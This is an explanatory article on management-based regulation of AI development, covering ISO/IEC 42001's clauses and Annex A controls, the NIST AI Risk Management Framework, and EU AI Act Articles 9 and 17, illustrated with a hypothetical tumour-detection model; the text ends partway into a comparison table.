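# Management-system standards for AI development and the human oversight of training

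## What is a management-system standard?

A management-system standard is a set of requirements for how an organisation runs its work. An organisation that follows one sets objectives, assesses what could go wrong, assigns responsibility, keeps records, checks results and corrects failures. These standards seldom specify how safe the finished product must be. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Similar standards now exist for AI development, and legislators have written the same idea into law.

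A program that flags possible tumours on chest scans might miss one, and if the radiologist trusts the program, the patient goes home untreated. A regulator could respond with a prescriptive rule, which names the specific action, design or prohibition a firm must follow. For example, it could require developers to train such programs on scans in which radiologists have outlined every tumour by hand. It could instead set a performance standard, such as detecting at least 95 of every 100 tumours in a fixed collection of test scans, and let developers choose how to meet it. Or it could require each developer to work out how its own program might miss disease, choose measures against that, check that the measures work, and keep records an inspector can read. Legal scholars call this last approach management-based regulation.

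To prescribe a method, regulators must know which method works and keep that knowledge current as the technology changes. To set a detection rate, they must be able to define and measure the outcome. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that regulators will have the capacity to prescribe methods, and expects that for many algorithms they will find no test clear enough to enforce. The tumour detector is easier to test than most, because a biopsy can show whether it missed a tumour, and the misses can be counted. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accept that narrow tools such as an AI-assisted car brake can be given an ordinary performance test. Their doubts are mainly about general-purpose models, which have too many uses to test one by one.

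### Where a rule intervenes

The standard definition comes from Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*. They divide what any organisation does into planning, acting and output. A rule about technology or procedure applies at the acting stage, and a performance standard applies at the output stage. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage, by requiring firms to do their own planning and write their own internal rules to serve a public goal that the government has chosen. The government usually lists what a plan must contain, such as hazard identification, measures to reduce the risk, monitoring, staff training and a way to evaluate the whole plan, but firms choose the measures themselves. Some regulators approve plans in advance, others only inspect them later, and some rely on private auditors.

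The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, classifies rules more finely, using two distinctions. A rule can require means (taking a particular action) or ends (achieving or avoiding a particular outcome). It can also target one contributor to a problem (the micro level) or the problem as a whole (the macro level).

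| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to a certain level |
| **Macro** | Establish and execute a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The rule about hand-outlined scans is micro-means, and the 95 per cent detection rate is micro-ends. The duty to find and control the risk of missed disease is macro-means, the Academies' name for management-based regulation. The remaining cell, macro-ends, covers general duties and liability. If a missed tumour harms someone, a court makes the developer pay, and that prospect makes developers careful beforehand.

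The grid is useful mainly because the everyday labels are ambiguous. Some professionals use "performance-based" for a required detection rate, and others use it for a required management programme. "Prescriptive" is also ambiguous. The National Academies point out that a management rule is prescriptive too, since firms must manage themselves in the way it specifies and may not substitute another.

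Regulators can combine rules from different cells. The Academies' committee studied pipelines in the United States and Canada and offshore oil in the United States and the North Sea. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, reported that regulators in all of these cases used every type of rule. The European Union's AI Act also mixes them. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for the statistical properties of training data, and requires developers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process.

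### Plan, do, check, act

Most management systems follow a loop that engineers call plan-do-check-act, or the Deming cycle, after the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. For the tumour detector, it might run like this.

- **Plan.** The developer sets an objective for missed tumours and lists ways the program could fall short. One candidate is that the training scans all came from a single make of scanner.
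- **Do.** Staff obtain scans from other machines, train the program on them and record what they did.
- **Check.** Testers measure the miss rate separately for each make of scanner, and an internal auditor looks at whether the team followed its own procedure.
- **Act.** If one scanner still produces too many misses, the developer fixes the program. It also changes whatever in its process let the problem through, so that the next version does not repeat it.

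Then the cycle starts again. The developer chooses the objective in the planning step, and it can run the cycle perfectly with a modest objective.

ISO builds its management standards around this loop, and it gives them all the same skeleton, the "harmonised structure". ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft guide for the committees that write management-system standards (MSS), supplies identical clause numbers, titles and core text, with "XXX" wherever a committee should insert its own subject: quality, energy, road safety. Clauses 1 to 3 hold the scope, references and definitions. The requirements sit in clauses 4 to 10:

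- Clause 4, context: what the organisation does, who has a stake in it, and which activities the system covers.
- Clause 5, leadership: a policy from top management, and named responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: risks, opportunities and objectives.
- Clause 7, support: resources, competent staff, and documents.
- Clause 8, operation: carrying out the work under control.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: measurement, internal audit, and review by management.
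- Clause 10, improvement: correcting failures and their causes.

Clause 6 covers the "plan" stage of the cycle, clauses 7 and 8 cover "do", clause 9 covers "check" and clause 10 covers "act". Because the standards share this text, a small edit to it can change many of them. For example, the 2023 draft proposed adding a sentence to clause 4 that would require every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it, and ISO expected that sentence to appear in all its management standards.

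Under the definitions that management-system standards share, an auditor compares an organisation largely with its own plans, which affects how much readers can conclude from conformity. A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, and the requirements include those the organisation adopted for itself. Effectiveness is the extent to which the organisation carried out its planned activities and achieved its planned results.

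ISO's rules for committees (ISO, 2021) forbid management-system standards from including product specifications, test methods or performance levels for what the organisation makes. Such a standard therefore cannot set a minimum detection rate for tumours. That requirement would have to come from a separate product standard, a law or a customer. The introduction to ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the current ISO 9001, describes its requirements as "complementary to requirements for products and services".

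### Where the approach came from

ISO's oldest management-system standard is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. ISO first published it in 1987 and launched the sixth edition on 16 September 2026 (ISO, 2026). More than one million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an article by the American standards body ANSI. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, followed in the 1990s and applies the same loop to pollution and waste.

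Governments came to the idea by other routes, mostly independently of one another, Coglianese and Lazer found. American meat inspectors had long judged carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which is little use against bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which the Food and Drug Administration had begun requiring of other food producers in 1995. Under HACCP, a plant charts its process from delivery onwards and lists the hazards at each stage. It then identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point, the plant sets its own limit, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do when a reading falls outside it. The plant needs no approval before it starts, but it breaks the law if its plan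 turns out to be inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

Chemical safety changed in a similar way after 1984, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. A 1992 US rule requires firms that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write procedures to reduce the risk, and make sure staff follow them.

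Meat plants and chemical works vary too much for a single list of instructions, and their worst outcomes are hard to observe until they happen. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation is most promising under roughly these conditions. AI developers meet them at least as well, which is a reason to try the approach but not evidence that it works.

### Three degrees of legal force

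The same requirement, "assess your risks and keep records", can bind a company weakly or strongly depending on where it appears.

Voluntary standards are at the weak end of the range, and ISO's are voluntary because it has no power to compel anyone to follow them. According to ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, some of its management standards set requirements and others give guidance, and an organisation can claim to meet only the first kind. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, contains requirements, so an outside body can certify a company against it. A voluntary standard can still be hard to avoid in practice. In 1999 Ford made certification to ISO 14001 a condition for its suppliers, which left those that wanted its business little choice.

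A standard carries more legal weight when a law cites it. European legislators often write a broad duty and leave the detail to a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company may prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the case itself. The European standards bodies wrote EN 18286, on quality management for AI, for this purpose.

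The strongest requirements for a management system come from statute. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, the US Congress ordered the Department of Labor to write the chemical safety rule. Article 9 of the EU AI Act likewise requires developers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system throughout each AI system's life. These duties apply whether or not a company seeks certification, and certification to a voluntary standard does not by itself fulfil them.

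### How developers train a model

Whether or not it is legally binding, a management system for AI has to apply to decisions that people make, and many of the important ones come during training. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a very long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Rather than setting these by hand, the developer shows the network examples. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong the network's answers are, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score. This process repeats a huge number of times.

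For the tumour detector, a common loss for a single scan is

$$L = -\,w\,y\ln p \;-\; (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the scan contains a tumour and 0 if it does not, $p$ is the network's estimated probability of a tumour, and $w$ is a weight that the developer picks. If $w = 1$, the loss for a scan with a tumour and $p = 0.1$ is about 2.3, the same as for a healthy scan with $p = 0.9$, so a confident miss and an equally confident false alarm count the same. If $w = 5$, the loss for the miss rises to about 11.5 while the loss for the false alarm stays at 2.3, so training pushes the network towards flagging doubtful scans. Fewer tumours then go undetected, but more healthy patients have needless biopsies. Leaving $w$ out is the same as setting it to 1, so engineers make this choice even if they never think about it. ISO's shared clauses don't mention loss functions, so a management system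 built on them covers the choice of $w$ only if the developer's own plan does.

People can also intervene before training, when engineers decide which data to collect and radiologists label the scans. Mistakes made at this stage are hard to see later. Coglianese and Crum recount that Amazon trained an experimental hiring program on past applications, which came overwhelmingly from men. The program favoured men, and Amazon abandoned it.

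**Pre-training** is the long first phase of training, which uses a large, general collection of data. An image network might learn from everyday photographs, while a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of writing. People can review only a tiny fraction of this material, but engineers and managers can choose the mixture of data, authorise the run, monitor its measurements, stop it, or go back to a saved copy of the model.

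**Fine-tuning** continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and individual experts have much more influence at this stage. Radiologists can supply labelled scans, for example, and human raters compare pairs of a chatbot's answers. The company that fine-tunes a network is often not the one that pre-trained it. A medical software firm may start from a network that someone else pre-trained and inherit choices about data that it did not see and cannot change.

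*Taking Training Seriously* (Coglianese and Crum, 2024) describes three ways to feed expert knowledge into training: through the data, the network's architecture (the layout of its calculation), or the loss function. It says that training is arguably the only time when people can oversee what a network teaches itself. That seems right about what the network learns, but people keep some control over how its output is used. After training, the developer of the tumour detector can still lower the probability at which the program raises a flag, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, without changing any parameters.

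That choice is part of **evaluation**, when testers run the finished network on unseen scans. They can break the miss rate down by scanner, age group or tumour size and send the work back if a figure looks bad. Outside reviewers can also test the network at this point if the developer gives them access, and a manager decides whether to release it. Scans that the team used to pick the flagging threshold no longer count as unseen, so a careful developer holds back another set for the final measurement.

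## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of an AI developer?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer of a tumour detector to work within an AI management system, with written objectives, named people in charge and records that an auditor can check. The developer still decides which scans to collect, how heavily to weight a missed tumour and when the detector is good enough to release. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission developed the standard jointly, as *Information technology* (2023), and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it without changes. Any organisation that provides or uses AI products can adopt the standard, so a hospital that buys the detector could run an AI management system too.

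In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Clauses 4 to 10 consist almost entirely of "shall" sentences, which an organisation must satisfy to claim conformity. The notes beneath them contain only explanations and suggestions. Many of the requirements are to have a process, without a description of what a good one looks like. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can draw on other frameworks and their own experience instead.

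### Context and leadership (clauses 4 and 5)

Clause 4 requires the developer to identify the issues inside and outside the company that affect whether its management system will work. It must also consider the intended purpose of each AI system and determine its own role. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's pre-trained network, for example, may be both a producer of AI and a customer for it. The developer then lists the people and bodies with a stake in its work, such as patients, hospitals and regulators, and what each requires. It decides which of those requirements the management system will address.

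The developer also sets the scope of the management system and writes it down. Under the clause, a company can include its tumour detector and leave out the research team training the next model, as long as it has considered the issues and requirements it identified. Anyone relying on a company's claim to follow the standard should therefore read the scope first.

Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. They must also provide resources and build the system into ordinary business operations. They must give someone the authority to make sure the system conforms to the standard, and give someone the job of reporting to them on its performance. One person could do both. The clause does not require an independent safety officer or a board committee.

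If the management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who run that part. A company that limits the system to its medical imaging division can meet clause 5 through the head of that division, without involving the chief executive.

### Planning (clause 6)

Clause 6 contains most of the AI-specific requirements. The developer first sets risk criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then needs processes for two separate assessments with similar names.

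The **AI risk assessment** starts with the developer identifying risks that would help or hinder its AI objectives. Risks can be good or bad because the standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The developer assesses each risk's consequences for the organisation, individuals and society and, where it makes sense, its likelihood. It then compares the results with its risk criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. The developer must design the process so that repeated assessments give "consistent, valid and comparable results".

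The clause on the **AI system impact assessment** requires the developer to determine how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of the system could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the technical and social context and local law. The assessment does not cover effects on the company itself. The clause does not require the developer to score the consequences or compare them with a threshold.

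Suppose the developer's objective is to shorten the time radiologists spend on each scan while missing fewer than 5 per cent of tumours. A hospital's change of scanner could push the miss rate above 5 per cent, so it belongs in the risk assessment. If an insurer obtained the detector's flags and used them to raise premiums, that would hurt patients without affecting either part of the objective. A risk assessment built around the objective could omit this harm, but an impact assessment that covered foreseeable misuse should include it.

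The developer must consider the results of the impact assessment when it assesses risk, but it need not change the product because of them. A manager could accept a risk of serious harm to patients if it fell within the company's own criteria.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of three AI governance frameworks, describes the impact assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact. Clause 6 contains no such threshold, but the guidance in Annex B recommends that organisations define when an assessment is needed, and lists the importance of the system's purpose and the sensitivity of its data as possible triggers. In practice, a company therefore has some room to assess its minor systems less often or less deeply.

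The rest of the clause covers objectives and changes. Objectives must be consistent with the AI policy and measurable "if practicable". For each one, the developer plans what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will finish and how it will judge the result. It must also make any changes to the management system in a planned way.

### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

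After assessing its risks, the developer decides what to do about them, a step the standard calls risk treatment. The measures it chooses are called controls. Annex A lists reference controls, each a sentence or two long, grouped by purpose.

| Heading in Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
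| Resources | 5 | Document the software tools behind the system |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess potential effects on society |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Define how to test the system, and the criteria for doing so |
| Data | 5 | Set data quality requirements and make sure the data meet them |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Write down processes for responsible use |
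| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among partners and suppliers |

That makes 38 controls. GSDC's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer*, from a training body, gives 37, but the standard's own table lists 38. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the controls to a Singaporean testing framework, lists the same 38. There are nine headings but ten stated objectives, because the life cycle group has one objective for managing development and another for the stages of the life cycle.

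A developer does not simply work down the list. Clause 6 sets out a sequence:

1. Choose how to treat each risk, taking the risk assessment into account.
2. Determine every control needed to carry out that treatment, whatever its source.
3. Compare those controls with Annex A, to check that nothing necessary is missing.
4. Add controls of its own where Annex A does not go far enough.
5. Write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the developer has included and excluded.
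6. Draw up a treatment plan, and get the designated managers to approve both the plan and the risks that will remain.

A developer must implement an Annex A control when it determines that the control is necessary. The annex is "normative", which in ISO's vocabulary means that it forms part of the requirements, and its controls use the word "shall". But under its opening paragraph, organisations need not use all of the controls and can design their own.

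Annex B, which gives guidance on each control, is also labelled normative, but it is written almost entirely with "should". The developer must consider the guidance but does not have to record whether it followed it. For testing, for example, Annex A requires the developer to define and document its verification and validation measures and specify criteria for their use. Annex B then recommends test data that represent the setting where people will use the system, acceptable error rates and criteria for release. A developer that adopts the control must have some testing measures and criteria, but it does not have to set an acceptable error rate. Annex B's guidance on training data and on human oversight during development is also advisory.

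#### What excluding a control involves

If the developer leaves out the control on data provenance, which calls for a defined process for recording where its data came from, it has to list the exclusion in the Statement of Applicability and give a reason. Acceptable reasons include that the risk assessment shows the control is unnecessary, or that the law and other external requirements don't call for it.

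If the risk assessment lists the risk that all the training scans came from one make of scanner, the exclusion is hard to defend, because the developer cannot track that risk without knowing where the scans came from. An auditor could record a nonconformity, since the developer has omitted a control that its own risk treatment needs. But if nobody thought of the scanner problem, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability will agree, and an auditor who compares only those two documents will find nothing wrong.

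A hospital that buys a finished detector can exclude many controls without harm. For example, it prepares no training data, so it has little use for a control on choosing data preparation methods.

Other exclusions would change nothing, because clauses 4 to 10 impose the same duties. A developer that excluded the control on AI policy would still need a policy under clause 5, and clause 6 would still require impact assessments. By contrast, the specific duties on data quality, testing, event logs and a channel for staff to report concerns appear only in Annex A. These are some of the most important parts of the standard for an AI developer, but it can exclude them if it gives a reason.

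Outsiders may find it hard to tell which controls a developer has excluded. The developer must make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but it does not have to publish the exclusions.

### From support to improvement (clauses 7 to 10)

**Clause 7, support**, covers the people and paperwork needed to carry out the plan. The developer must determine what skills people need if their work affects its AI performance, make sure they have them, and keep evidence that they do. These people would normally include the radiologists who label scans. If someone lacks a skill, the developer can train them, move them or hire somebody else, and must then evaluate whether that worked. Everyone working under the developer's control must know about the AI policy, how they contribute to the management system and what happens if they do not follow it. The developer must also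 decide what it will communicate, when, how and to whom, and control its documents, including access, versions and how long it keeps them. The amount of paperwork can vary with the organisation's size and the complexity of its work.

**Clause 8, operation**, requires the developer to carry out the plan. The developer must set criteria for its processes, apply the controls it selected and monitor whether they work. It must also control relevant outside products and services, such as a pre-trained network or a contractor's labels. It must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change. The developer chooses the intervals, and the clause does not define "significant", so one company might reassess its detector after every retraining while another treats retraining on similar scans as routine. If a treatment does not work, the developer must review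 it and update the plan.

**Clause 9, performance evaluation**, requires the developer to decide what to measure, how and when, and to keep the results. The developer must also run internal audits at planned intervals, using impartial auditors who check the management system against the standard and the company's own requirements. Top management must then review the system, looking at unfinished actions from earlier reviews, relevant changes, and trends in audit results, measurements and nonconformities, and make decisions about improvements.

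**Clause 10, improvement**, sets out what to do after a nonconformity. For example, a team might release a new version of the detector without measuring the miss rate separately for each make of scanner, which the company's procedure requires. The team then has to correct the lapse and deal with any consequences, which might mean running the test late and warning hospitals about the result. The developer also reviews why the lapse happened and whether it has happened elsewhere. It makes any changes needed to prevent a repeat, checks that they worked, and records the nonconformity and its response.

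A missed tumour is not automatically a nonconformity. If the developer set a limit of 5 per cent for missed tumours and the detector misses 4 per cent, those misses do not show that the developer failed to meet any requirement of its management system.

### Does the standard limit how much risk a developer can accept?

Critics sometimes object that a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while accepting any level of risk it likes, and the text mostly supports this objection. Clause 6 requires the organisation to establish its own risk criteria, and a manager it designates accepts the remaining risk. None of the clauses or controls sets a maximum error rate, prohibits a use or bans training any kind of model. The lack of a maximum error rate follows from ISO's drafting rules.

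Two developers could therefore set limits of 5 and 15 per cent for missed tumours and both conform to the standard. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the first limit allows up to 50 misses and the second up to 150.

The choice of measure matters as much as the number. Annex B uses the F1 score as an example of a performance measure that an organisation might pick. It is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

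where $TP$ is the number of tumours found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of tumours missed. Take two versions of the detector, both tested on a set of scans that includes 1,000 tumours. The first misses 50 tumours and raises 150 false alarms, which gives a score of about 0.90. The second misses 150 and raises 50 false alarms, for a score of about 0.89. The scores are almost the same, although the second version misses three times as many tumours. The guidance does recommend choosing the measure in light of the harm that each kind of error causes. But the developer makes that judgement, and then sets the score its system has to reach.

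A system that fails its documented criteria can still be released. Annex B recommends that the developer reconsider or manage the shortcomings, which can include reconsidering the performance requirements themselves. The control on deployment is firmer. It requires the developer to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met" before deployment, but lets the developer decide which requirements are appropriate.

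The standard still places some limits on the choice. To conform, a developer must decide what risk is acceptable, carry out the impact assessment, and have its managers approve the remaining risk. A few controls also set fixed minimums, such as keeping event logs at least while the system is in use. These are limits on procedure. They allow an auditor to see a lenient choice, but such a choice does not itself breach the standard.

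ISO/IEC 42001 sets no level of acceptable risk, but a company that follows it may well be subject to a level that someone else has set. The developer's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and its objectives must take those requirements into account. If the law bans a use of AI, or a hospital's contract requires a 95 per cent detection rate, the developer should build that into its management system. Dhiman likewise reads the standard as leaving the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

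### Companion guidance and the NIST framework

Because the standard gives little detail on methods, developers tend to use it with other documents. ISO/IEC 23894, which the notes in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 refer to, gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment and was published between October 2024 and September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the plan of the subcommittee that writes ISO and IEC's AI standards. The main American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023.

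| Document | Purpose | Audience | Certifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society | Organisations that carry out impact assessments | No |
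| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary outcomes for managing AI risk | Organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI | No |

The NIST framework groups its outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets the organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, but it is more explicit about what should happen next. One outcome is that the developer demonstrates before deployment that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed what the developer will tolerate. Another is a decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead. NIST matched its outcomes to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and for this decision it cites only passages from Annex B, where the matching advice on release criteria and sign-offs is optional.

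Companies often use such comparisons to run one set of controls for several frameworks. This saves work, but Dhiman warns that the comparisons can hide the documents' different purposes. NIST's framework is about managing risk over the life of an AI system, while ISO/IEC 42001 is about the organisation that manages that risk. NIST also has a 2024 profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers twelve areas of risk and suggests more than two hundred actions, whereas none of the 38 controls in Annex A is specific to generative AI.

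Voluntary documents like these can have legal effects. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence in court.

### European adoption and possible revision

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. Under the foreword to the European edition, national standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This applied in all CEN member countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

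CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, so a developer that already conformed had nothing new to do. This adoption does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 for that purpose.

No revision of ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in ISO's work programme in mid-2026. The AI subcommittee's business plan lists only an assessment, in the next 36 months, of whether to revise existing standards. NIST has begun revising its own framework.

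ISO and IEC are amending ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary on which ISO/IEC 42001 relies, to cover generative AI. They have also started work on ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice. ISO says the guide will include the skills that people who work on AI management systems need. There seems to be demand for such help. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005 and the NIST framework, and found detailed requirements for the structure of a risk assessment but too little guidance on how to carry one out.

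## What does the EU AI Act require of providers of high-risk systems?

From 2 August 2028, the EU AI Act will require a company that sells an AI tumour detector in the European Union to run a quality management system (Article 17) and a risk management system (Article 9). These duties apply to the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. This includes companies based outside the EU that sell there.

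ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose which of its products the management system covers and how much risk to accept. Under the Act, a provider must cover all its high-risk systems and has less freedom to decide how much risk to accept for them.

### Which systems count as high-risk?

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. The first covers AI in products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. By the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The tumour detector meets this test because software that guides a diagnosis is a medical device, and EU law requires an outside body to assess it.

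The second route is Annex III, which lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list covers programs that rank job applicants, like the one Amazon abandoned.

A provider can conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that files job applications by date might qualify. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a program that scores applicants on their work history would not qualify. The provider does not need prior approval for its conclusion, but it must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

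The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified that registration and kept the duty to document. It also tightened the meaning of "safety component". Under its recitals, a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that stops a lift door closing on a passenger has a safety function, while software intended only to shorten waiting times does not.

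The same amendment postponed the duties by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

### The quality management system

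Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system that "ensures compliance" with the Act. They must document it in written policies, procedures and instructions that cover at least the thirteen points listed in (a) to (m).

| Function | Points | What the provider must set out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | (a), (e) | A compliance strategy, including how it will manage changes to the system; the technical standards it applies, and how it will meet any requirement they do not cover |
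| Design and testing | (b), (c), (d) | Methods for design, development and quality control; tests before, during and after development, and how often to run them |
| Data | (f) | Procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data, and for anything else it does with data before release |
| Risk | (g) | The risk management system of Article 9 |
| After release | (h), (i) | Monitoring of the system in use; reporting of serious incidents |
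| Communication and records | (j), (k) | How it deals with authorities, customers and others; how it keeps its documents |
| Resources and responsibility | (l), (m) | Resources, including security of supply; who answers for each of these points, among managers and other staff |

Several of these points apply while the detector is still in training. Point (d) requires some testing before the network is finished. Point (f) covers the radiologists' labels and the decision to filter out blurred scans. Point (a) requires a company that retrains its detector on scans from a new machine to have a procedure for deciding whether the change is large enough to need a new assessment of the product.

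Article 17 mostly lists the subjects that a provider's quality management system must cover and leaves their content to the provider. For example, the provider must have test procedures and set how often they are carried out, but the article doesn't specify the tests or their frequency. It resembles the food and chemical safety rules of the 1990s in this respect. Much of the substance comes from other articles, including Article 10 on training data and Article 14 on human oversight of the system in use. The provider uses the quality management system to make sure it meets those requirements.

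The paperwork can vary with the provider's size, but Article 17 does not let small companies offer less protection. The Act originally let only microenterprises meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, and the 2026 amendment extended this to all small and medium-sized enterprises. Many providers already have a quality system. Medical device law has long required one, so the maker of the tumour detector can add the thirteen points to its existing system.

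Regulation 2026/1744 also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for products such as medical devices, where the law on those products already provides equivalent protection. The maker of the detector therefore cannot yet be sure that every duty described here will apply to it in full in 2028.

### The risk management process

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through a regularly reviewed process that runs throughout the system's life. For the tumour detector, the process might go as follows.

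1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the detector as intended. It finds that the program may miss tumours on scans from an unfamiliar machine.
2. It estimates how serious those risks are, and considers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well. A busy radiologist might stop looking at scans that the program has not flagged.
3. After release, it evaluates further risks that show up in monitoring data, such as a rise in missed tumours after hospitals change their imaging settings.
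4. It adopts measures against the risks it has identified, and tests the detector to find out which measures work.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design and development "as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give users the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. For example, if a provider could reduce a risk by training its network on scans from more machines, a warning in the manual is not enough.

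Article 9 also requires testing before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. Suppose the threshold is a maximum miss rate of 5 per cent, and the detector misses 50 of 1,000 tumours in the test. The measured rate is 5 per cent, but with a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 6 per cent. A careful provider would decide in advance whether the measured rate or the top of that range has to meet the threshold. Article 9 doesn't specify which of the two to use or what the threshold should be.

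#### How much risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes this judgement. The provider makes it first, and an assessor or public authority can later dispute it.

A developer that accepts a 15 per cent limit for missed tumours can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, but under Article 9 it would have to justify that limit further. If training on a wider set of scans would bring its miss rate down to 8 per cent, its managers' approval of the 15 per cent limit would not be enough to justify it.

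"As far as technically feasible" is still an inexact test. A detector that flags every scan misses no tumours but is useless, so a provider has to trade misses against false alarms, and technical feasibility does not determine how many of each to accept. Cost can also matter, because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design, development or technical information, and a company could argue that a very expensive measure isn't reasonable.

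These leave room for a provider that wants to do little. Article 9 is still stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, because the provider has to justify the remaining risk in light of what it could have done to reduce it, and an authority can reject that justification.

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286:2026, the European standard for putting Article 17 into practice. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as containing requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The standard covers governance, control over the system's life cycle, and documentation.

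Clause 3 of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines terms from management systems and terms from the AI Act in separate groups. Combining the two vocabularies matters most for the word "quality". ISO 9001 concerns customers' requirements as well as legal ones, whereas EN 18286 treats quality as compliance with regulation. A fast, popular tumour detector would fall short on quality in this sense if its maker had no procedure for reporting serious incidents, while a slow, unpopular one could pass if its maker complied with the regulation.

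The European Commission considered adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it reported that it had assessed the standard against Article 17 and found it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and a different overall objective.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Articles 9 and 17 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
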